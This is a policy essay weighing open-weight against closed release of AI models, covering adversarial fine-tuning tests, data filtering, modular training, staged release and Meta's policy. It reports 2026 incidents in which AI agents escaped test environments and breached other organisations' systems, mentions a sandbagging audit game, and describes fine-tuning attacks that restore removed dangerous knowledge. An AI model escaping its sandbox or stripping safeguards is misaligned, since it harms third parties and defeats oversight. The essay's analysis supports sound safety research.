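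The risk of theft adds up across companies. Nobody has a good estimate of it, but suppose that each of five laboratories has a 2% chance every year of losing its best weights to someone who posts them online. The chance of at least one such leak within three years is then 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. That risk is serious, but publishing the weights would raise it to 100%. Theft is therefore a good argument for better security, and it supports open release only if security is hopeless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that companies could make some improvements fairly quickly, although securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

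Closed models also leave their users dependent on the provider and its government. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026, customers had no copy to fall back on. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that America's ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would harm the economies that build on American AI and the companies that sell it, according to *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* on the legal site Mondaq. Open weights solve this problem for anyone with the hardware to run them.

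Open weights are less help when many users share the same flaw. Kapoor and colleagues compare widespread reliance on one model with the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre, which exposed computers everywhere because so many used chips of similar design. They argue that open models lead to more variety, since people can customise them. But customised models may inherit weaknesses from the original, and a large share of new models on Hugging Face start from Alibaba's Qwen. When thousands of products use the same open-weight model, nobody can switch it off for all of them at once, but a flaw in it could still affect them all.

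### Accidents inside closed laboratories

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 incident report. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported that month in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

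These delays support the complaint that failures at closed laboratories stay hidden. In the first case, the victim told the public about the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. In the second, months passed before outsiders heard about the earliest tests. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, noted growing calls for OpenAI to release more details. But outsiders could not have learned about either company's test set-up by examining a published model.

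Sanfilippo argues from the attack on Hugging Face that the first serious AI accident is likely to happen inside a leading laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model or using it carelessly. This is plausible because the most capable models exist there first, before anybody knows what they can do, and the 2026 incidents followed this pattern. They show that a dangerous model can do harm before anybody publishes it.

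The incidents don't show that publishing models would prevent such accidents, because a company that plans to release its weights has to train and test the model first, and can make the same mistakes. Z.ai also let GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments before release, and one of those environments could have failed as OpenAI's did. The incidents are evidence for inspecting laboratories and requiring them to report accidents, whether or not they release their weights. Sanfilippo himself doesn't think a single company should judge the safety of its own model, and wants an international organisation of experts to take part.

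His claim is also about the first accident, not the total. OpenAI could stop its agents once it had identified them. After publication, thousands of people can run the same model as an agent, most of them with less security expertise than OpenAI, and no single company can stop all the copies. However, Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. That fairly describes the evidence in 2026, but it is only weakly reassuring because developers cannot see how people use downloaded models, which would make accidents harder to detect and trace.

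### "Others will release it anyway"

Developers often defend a release by saying that someone else would soon publish a similar model. The argument can be sound for an individual developer. If three comparable open-weight models already exist, withholding a fourth protects hardly anyone. This was roughly OpenAI's position with gpt-oss-120b.

The argument is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead. Anthropic, for example, gave defenders about five months by keeping Mythos Preview closed. Restraint can be worthwhile even if it only delays a release, as long as people use the time.

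The claim that others will release an equally good model anyway is also a weaker argument for publishing than it seems. If they certainly will, most of the benefits will arrive without this release too. A hospital that could use either model gains little from having both. The developer may still want the customers, prestige and influence that come with being first, but those don't give the public a reason to want the release.

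For all developers together, the argument becomes circular. Each cites the others' releases, which the others justify in the same way. As an illustration, suppose that ten companies are able to publish a dangerous model, that each has a 20% chance of doing so independently of the rest, and that the harm is the same whether one publishes or all ten do. Any one company can calculate that the chance of the other nine all holding back is

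0.8⁹ ≈ 13%,

so its own decision makes a difference only about one time in eight. Yet the chance that at least one of the ten publishes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

If all ten agreed to hold back and kept their word, it would be zero. Each company is right that it has little influence alone, but we can't infer from this what the ten could achieve by agreement.

Such an agreement is hard to reach because it works well only if every company joins. On the same numbers, restraint by five of the ten would lower the chance of a release only from 89% to 67%, and a single company outside the agreement would leave it at 20%. Amodei accepts this point in his Anthropic post, where he writes that safety testing has to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible because China would benefit too. The United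 States has left open-weight models out of its own voluntary tests, which makes it harder to propose global testing to other countries.

### Less harm and less domination

Advocates of openness often claim both that it reduces accidents and misuse and that it stops a few companies or governments from dominating everyone else. Either claim can be true without the other. A regional government that runs its own copy of a model in a minority language benefits from being less dependent on foreign companies, even if the same release also helps a fraudster write messages in that language.

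The case against domination seems to me the stronger of the two, though "seems" is all the evidence allows.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about how restrictions would affect liberty and innovation than about security. Kapoor and colleagues explain that openness spreads power partly by letting users change a model's behaviour to suit their own values, whereas the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say.

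However, open weights spread only some kinds of power. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing. Downloading a model also doesn't give people the means to train the next one. Meta has stopped publishing its best models, starting with Muse Spark, and people who keep using Llama will gradually fall behind. And publishing some models doesn't stop a government from building a better one in secret, which is Amodei's main fear.

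Sanfilippo regards domination as a safety problem in itself. He thinks the greatest danger is that a few chief executives, whom nobody chose for the task, make decisions on which humanity's survival may depend. Someone who agrees could reasonably accept more computer crime in return for a wider distribution of power. That wider distribution would not protect a hospital that loses its records to an attacker using an open model, so supporters of the trade need to say how much additional harm they would accept and who would suffer it.

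## What can be done before an irreversible release

A developer that can't repair a model after publishing it has to deal with the danger beforehand. It can test what an attacker might turn the model into, keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, let outsiders examine the model while changes are still possible, or decide not to publish.

### Testing what an attacker could make of a model

Developers have often judged an open-weight model's safety by how reliably it refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that this only measures the published version, whereas a determined attacker will use a modified one. They work at OpenAI, and before the company published gpt-oss-120b they modified the model themselves, trying to make it as capable as possible in biology and in computer attacks. OpenAI kept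 these modified versions private.

They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. A state that could do so would have little need of OpenAI's weights. They judged how dangerous the resulting model was by comparing it with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" level of risk. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. They judged marginal risk by comparing the resulting model with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

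The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical biological know-how, but lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. The slightly lower score mentioned earlier may be the unmodified version's. The modified model was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests at least one competitor came close to the version OpenAI planned to publish.

A model's refusals can hide what it is capable of. On one test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model scored higher than OpenAI's approximate baseline of 20% for human experts. On a separate measure, finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the modified model still did worse than experts.

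In computer security, modification made little difference. Any improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might be feasible when searching source code in private, but would risk discovery on a live system. These results date from August 2025. A year later GLM-5.3 was producing working attacks on Chrome, so the same kind of test could produce much more worrying results for a 2026 model.

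OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests as an outside check. On average, the modified versions did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio didn't test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking because both came out after it had finished, so the baseline for marginal risk had changed before OpenAI published its model.

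OpenAI did not modify its competitors' models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This error makes gpt-oss look riskier by comparison, which is the safer way to be wrong. Other errors point the opposite way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialised training data was limited, that better tools around the model might have raised its scores, and that an attacker might restore knowledge OpenAI had filtered out. In general,

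highest capability found = maximum over the modifications tried ≤ maximum over all possible modifications.

A test result that shows danger is therefore a good reason not to publish the model, but a reassuring one shows only that these testers, with these methods, failed to make it dangerous. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, similarly told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

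*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which quotes him, adds an example from the same month. After extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately well-funded state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected that ruling out the next level of danger might soon be difficult or impossible. Anthropic could still release the model and monitor its use, whereas a developer with the same doubts about an open-weight model must either publish without monitoring or wait.

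### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and make the dangerous information still in its weights accessible. If the model never learned that information, an attacker has to supply it. Some developers therefore filter dangerous material out of the training data.

OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially on biological weapons, out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Its closed model o4-mini was trained without this halving and was about as good on general tests, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better than gpt-oss on biology, but it did not. Halving a large dataset may leave most of the important facts in it, because different texts repeat them.

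A more thorough filter worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from EleutherAI and AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Their software searched each document for terms connected with biological threats. If it found at least two, a small classifier judged whether the document was about a dangerous subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training set. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

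The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with a public set of biology questions that are related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model could get 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess. They also used a harder format in which a model couldn't compare the answers. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format, and their general knowledge had not suffered.

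O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on documents about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the best alternative safeguard. Resistance to ordinary fine-tuning matters because companies that adapt a model for honest purposes often weaken its safeguards by accident.

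The attack was nevertheless small, using about 0.05% as much text as the original training and about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At an assumed $4 per chip per hour, the computing would cost about $140. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to mount such an attack could easily run it for longer. They expect good data to be a bigger obstacle than computing, since the public questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. But they admit that nobody understands well how much effort an attacker would need to assemble such material.

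Filtered models can also use information that someone gives them, and they did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, largely prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That is reasonable if the passage contains everything the person needs, but less so if the model has to explain it or combine it with other sources.

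Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing precise scientific knowledge than for removing general tendencies. Models trained without toxic text, for example, have sometimes been easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A programmer must recognise a memory error to fix it, and an attacker needs the same skill to exploit it. Filtering is therefore most promising for biology, the subject of Amodei's main example, and least promising for computer attacks, where the evidence of danger in 2026 is strongest.

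### Putting sensitive knowledge in removable modules

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but each version would need its own expensive training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a way to get many versions from a single training run.

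Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of that part of the layer is

output = E₀(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + mₙEₙ(h),

where h is the input, E₀ is the main part and E₁ to Eₙ are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is switched on and 0 if someone has removed it. When the training text is about virology, the software always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the model only some of the time (about half, in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore builds up mostly in its own module. When the text is general, the software updates the main part and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.

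To measure what a model has lost, Roland and colleagues compare its prediction errors with those an ordinary model made during training. If the ordinary model needed 60% of its training to predict virology text as well as the tested model does, the score is 0.6. Much of the skill in predicting a virology paper comes from knowing English and general science, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that the tested model has 60% of the ordinary model's knowledge of viruses.

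In a small experiment with children's stories, removing one topic's module lowered the score for that topic to 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never seen the topic. The researchers then trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Removing a module again worked about as well as filtering, and GRAM needed a fifth of the computing power to produce the five versions they compared. Because the modules work in any combination, four of them give 2⁴ = 16 possible versions.

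GRAM did better than filtering when half of the training texts had no subject label. Its average score on removed subjects was 0.60 (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for filtering, which treated unlabelled texts as general and kept them. The researchers suspect that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. This could be a practical advantage, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

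Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could remove the sensitive modules before publishing a model's weights and offer the complete version as a service to approved laboratories. In principle, though, someone who stole a module could attach it to the public copies. Each module in the 800-million-weight model had about 49 million weights, so the stolen file would be far smaller than a whole model.

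Roland and colleagues tested resistance to further training with only about half a million tokens for each removed subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. The largest model had 5 billion weights, and its developers had not trained it to follow instructions. As the models grew, removal deprived them of a larger share of the progress an ordinary model would have made. But the researchers caution that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A sufficiently large model might therefore become dangerous even without the relevant module. Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

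The three research teams prepared for very different attackers.

| Work | Largest model tested | What the attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Spend a million dollars or more, with expert staff |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Train on 300 million tokens, for about 17 hours on two chips |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion weights | Train on half a million tokens for each subject |

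Nobody has shown that a model with missing knowledge would withstand the first of these attackers. A developer could test this by giving a filtered or modular model to a team like OpenAI's and having the team try to restore the missing knowledge.

Even if these safeguards prove strong, they will remove abilities that defenders need. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, closed models refused to help. An open-weight model without a cybersecurity module would not have refused, but it might have been useless for the task. The better such a safeguard works, the less the published model can contribute to shared defence in that field.

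### Letting outsiders look first

Staged release gives people limited access before the developer decides whether to publish everything. Casper and colleagues explain that this approach lets developers look for unexpected uses and change their safeguards or plans in time.

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, because it worried about misuse such as automated disinformation. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then researchers at Brown University had published their own replication. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may be because the danger was small, or because misuse was hard to detect, especially once people were running the smaller versions on their own machines.

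Recent delays have been much shorter. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service for twelve days before publishing it. Suppose that a model's users cause one serious, detectable incident a year on average, at random times. The chance of seeing at least one within t years is

1 − e^(−t),

which is about 4% for two weeks and 53% for the nine months OpenAI took over GPT-2. The rate is invented, but a short trial will miss most rare problems at any similar rate. An attacker who knows that the weights are coming can also wait for them, and avoid being watched.

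Two weeks is also little time for defenders. If they halve the number of unfixed flaws every two months, about 85% will remain when the weights come out. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 more than two weeks after the weights were released, so Z.ai could not have used the published findings to decide whether to release the model. The delay would be more useful if a developer gave evaluators the model at the start and promised not to release the weights until they had reported.

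Outsiders can also examine a model that its developer never intends to publish. A company can let chosen researchers see the model's activations, train it, or use a version that doesn't refuse requests. In the sandbagging game, auditors gained most from training the models. A company could allow this on its own computers without handing over the weights.

This kind of scrutiny has an important advantage. In the earlier example of the many-eyes premise, the public found 90% of a model's flaws, but only about 8% were repaired in an average copy because so few copies received the fixes. Suppose instead that a few evaluators find only 30% before release, and the developer fixes 90% of those. Every copy starts out with the repairs, so the total is

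0.3 × 0.9 × 1 = 27%.

A few evaluators with access to a model before its weights are released can do more good than a large group examining it afterwards, but only if the developer gives those early evaluators enough time and is willing to act on what they find.

Advocates of openness reply that a company that grants access can also narrow or withdraw it. The company chooses who takes part, how long they have and which parts of the model they see, and it may want to approve what they publish. Researchers may fear losing future access if they embarrass the company, which could lead them to soften their reports even if nobody asks them to. Governments can interfere as well. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable and Mythos would have interrupted any outside research that depended on them.

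Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a researcher. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study what each had learned and attack the safeguards in new ways. A university can keep using its copies even if EleutherAI dislikes the results. The reply is therefore a strong argument for having some capable open-weight models to study and for making access to closed ones a legal right, but it doesn't show that companies should publish the models that worry evaluators most.

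In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, an idea he calls close to a consensus. He welcomes industry proposals that would treat open and closed models alike, whatever their country of origin, and exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He also mentions the modular training work as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

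Treating all models alike would be fair only if the tests accounted for how each model will be made available. A tester who examined gpt-oss as OpenAI published it would have recorded a score of zero on the questions about creating biological threats. For an open-weight model, the law would also have to require tests of modified versions.

### Meta's retreat from its own argument

A developer can also decide not to publish. This choice has the advantage that it can change its mind later. Suppose that a model has probability p of being dangerous, that publishing it would then cause harm H, and that waiting has probability d of revealing the danger in time. If publication would bring benefits worth b a month, waiting m months is worthwhile when

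p × d × H > m × b.

With p = 5%, d = 50% and H equal to 100 months of benefits, the left side equals 2.5 months of benefits, so a two-month delay would be worthwhile but a six-month one would not. These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out what defenders could do during the delay. It also assumes that nobody else publishes a similar model in the meantime.

Meta, an enthusiastic advocate of openness, has faced this choice since 2024. Even in the year of his letter, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that it might not be safe to publish a model if AI's abilities changed significantly, according to Nolan. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta released its new leading model, Muse Spark, only in closed form.

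Meta returned to open weights on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark. The company also said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market.

On 15 October Meta published Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion weights, and described it as the most powerful open-weight model an American company had released. According to Mint (2026), Meta gave the model extra safety training because other people can modify it and run it independently, and said it had passed release criteria based on the company's Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Mint does not say what the criteria were. They matter more than the extra training, because users may be able to remove the safeguards that training builds in. The criteria would be reassuring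 if they included tests of deliberately modified versions of the model, like OpenAI's.

Meta had recently launched a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. TechCentral.ie reported that Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired to help lead its AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. He still expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it centred in the United States.

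Wang's policy is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's warnings. TechCentral.ie contrasts it with a podcast on which Zuckerberg suggested that competitors keeping their most powerful models secret could be dangerous. The two positions are compatible if "secret" means unavailable for use, because people can use a closed model without having its weights. But in that case, Anthropic or OpenAI could meet his objection by selling subscriptions to their models.

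We also can't tell how much safety influenced the decision. Security could mean preventing misuse or protecting Meta's technology from rivals, and performance isn't obviously a safety reason. Meta has spent heavily on its AI laboratory and has begun to charge for some uses of its models, so it has more to lose by giving away its best one than it did in 2024. A company might keep its newest model and publish an older or smaller one out of concern for either safety or revenue.

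### A premise with a limit

Meta's change of policy conflicts with the many-eyes premise in its general form, as Zuckerberg's caution in 2025 did. But it doesn't refute the premise, because Meta's reasons may be commercial, and outsiders may still find flaws that its staff missed, whatever Meta publishes.

A narrower version of the argument for open release fits both Meta's behaviour and the evidence about repairs. Publishing a model's weights can make it safer if even its worst modified version could do little serious harm. The flaws that remain in old copies are then tolerable, and public scrutiny helps the developer improve the next model. If a model is dangerous enough, misuse of a single unrepaired copy could do more harm than scrutiny prevents.

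This limited premise is more plausible, but it makes the case for safety depend much less on openness. Someone has to establish that a model is below the threshold before it is released, when only the developer and those it has given access can examine it, so public scrutiny comes too late to inform the decision.

Developers currently set the threshold mostly by themselves. OpenAI relied on its own definition of High, and Meta on its own framework. Both companies wanted to release a model, while a competitor that sells only closed models might be tempted to set the threshold too low. According to Tse and colleagues, no thresholds specific to open-weight models exist yet. Their framework, which Z.ai helped to write, borrows a system of red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. They argue that the warnings should come earlier for open-weight models, because monitoring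 and restricted access can reduce the danger from a closed model.

They would also take account of who might misuse the model, where people will use it, and how well society could cope. By that reasoning, the threshold for computer attacks could rise as defenders repair their systems, and the threshold for biology could rise with better ventilation and faster vaccines. Either threshold could also fall if attackers became better organised. The same model could therefore pass a test one year and fail it in a later one, but by then the developer could not recall weights it had already published.

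A threshold means little unless the testers also say which attacker they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance. A company could not then dismiss a worrying result by deciding that it had assumed an attacker with too much money.

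Governments could set thresholds with less commercial interest in the outcome than companies have, though they may favour their own companies. The European Union already has such a threshold in law. According to TechCentral.ie, its AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The European Commission can require an assessment before release and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta has refused to sign the code of conduct that accompanies these rules. Even a strict European test would only partly protect Europeans, because a model that failed it could be published in another country and downloaded in Europe.
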